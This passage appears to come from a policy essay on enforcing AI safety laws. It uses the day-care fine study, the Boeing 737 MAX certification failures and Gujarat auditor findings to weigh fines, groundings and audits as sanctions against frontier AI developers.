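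In the deterrence inequality, the day-care fine added 10 shekels to F but may have reduced L, which includes guilt and the fear of something worse, by more than that. Detection was certain, so a low p (the probability of detection) would not have been the problem. "A Fine Is a Price" accepts that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

California's $1 million cap is small enough to justify the comparison. Ten shekels was about 0.18 per cent of the average Israeli monthly salary at the time, and $1 million is about 0.02 per cent of OpenAI's monthly revenue. The theory about guilt may not apply well to a company with a legal department, but the theory about information could, because a developer knows from the published cap the largest penalty it can face for one violation. California has avoided much of this danger by keeping its general laws available, so a developer that pays the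 SB 53 penalty may still face worse consequences under those laws.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The aircraft maker Boeing is a closer match than the experiments, which provide little evidence about how a very large company acts under pressure from an equally large rival. In December 2010 its competitor Airbus launched the A320neo, a short-haul jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put bigger engines on its existing 737, which it could deliver much sooner.

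The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing wanted airlines to move their pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the officials who decided on training did not learn of the change in time, and the pilots' manual did not mention the system.

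The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft before anyone can fly passengers in it, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in this programme, supervised by about 45 people at an FAA office. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes published the results of a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39 per cent of the employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The Boeing employees who did the checking had a stronger form of the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had, because their client was also their employer.

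A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day and the EU did so a day later. The FAA followed on 13 March, and the US ban lasted 20 months.

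The fine was much smaller. In January 2021, more than two years after the first crash, Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The settlement also included $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

| Cost to Boeing | Amount | Days of revenue at the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 0.9 |
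| Whole settlement | $2.5 billion | 9 |
| Grounding, by Boeing's own estimates | More than $20 billion | More than 72 |

The grounding therefore cost Boeing over 80 times as much as the criminal penalty. It also protected passengers immediately, which a fine could not have done. Personal liability may deter managers in British finance, but in this case prosecutors charged only one technical employee, a former Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

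Congress had expanded delegation three weeks before the first crash. It partly reversed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who does work on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must examine critical features itself before it delegates decisions about them. The act kept delegation because the FAA did not have enough engineers to do without it.

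Commercial pressure soon affected this law too. The law required new aircraft to have a modern cockpit alert system after a deadline of December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

Boeing had another safety failure after settling with the Justice Department in 2021. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement but settled again, and a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025. The FAA responded more forcefully by limiting how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month and sending more inspectors into the factories.

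Authorities have more power over Boeing than over AI developers, because nobody can sell an airliner without a certificate, while most AI laws let developers launch a model without prior approval. Grounding also works well against airliners because they stay in service for decades, which no AI model does. But developers are more vulnerable to losing customers during a ban. Airlines that wanted to leave Boeing had to wait years for an Airbus, while a business can switch to another developer's model in days, so even a short ban could drive customers away permanently.

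### Six developers instead of hundreds of factories

The warning about auditors is the finding most likely to apply to frontier AI developers, because the same conflict of interest arose at both Boeing and small textile plants. The conflict could be worse at a large developer, whose contract may provide much of an auditor's income. The Gujarat finding that inspections need to be backed by a credible sanction should also apply, especially to a company that can afford to contest every citation.

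The effects are unlikely to be the same size for AI developers. The 9.4 per cent fall in injuries is an average across 409 small firms, but an authority responsible for six developers cares more about the worst one than the average. It is also doubtful that the benefit would last five years, because a developer may rebuild its safeguards for each new model, whereas a guard fitted to a saw stays there until someone removes it. Inspectors would get more lasting results by correcting habits, such as how staff respond to alerts.

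Authorities could also produce better evidence than these comparisons provide. Six companies are too few for an experiment, but each runs a very large number of tests. An authority could tell developers in advance that independent engineers will recheck a random sample of certain kinds of test, then compare how carefully staff monitored those kinds with how carefully they monitored the rest. It would need access to the developers' records, which the Commission can already demand for models that the AI Act covers.
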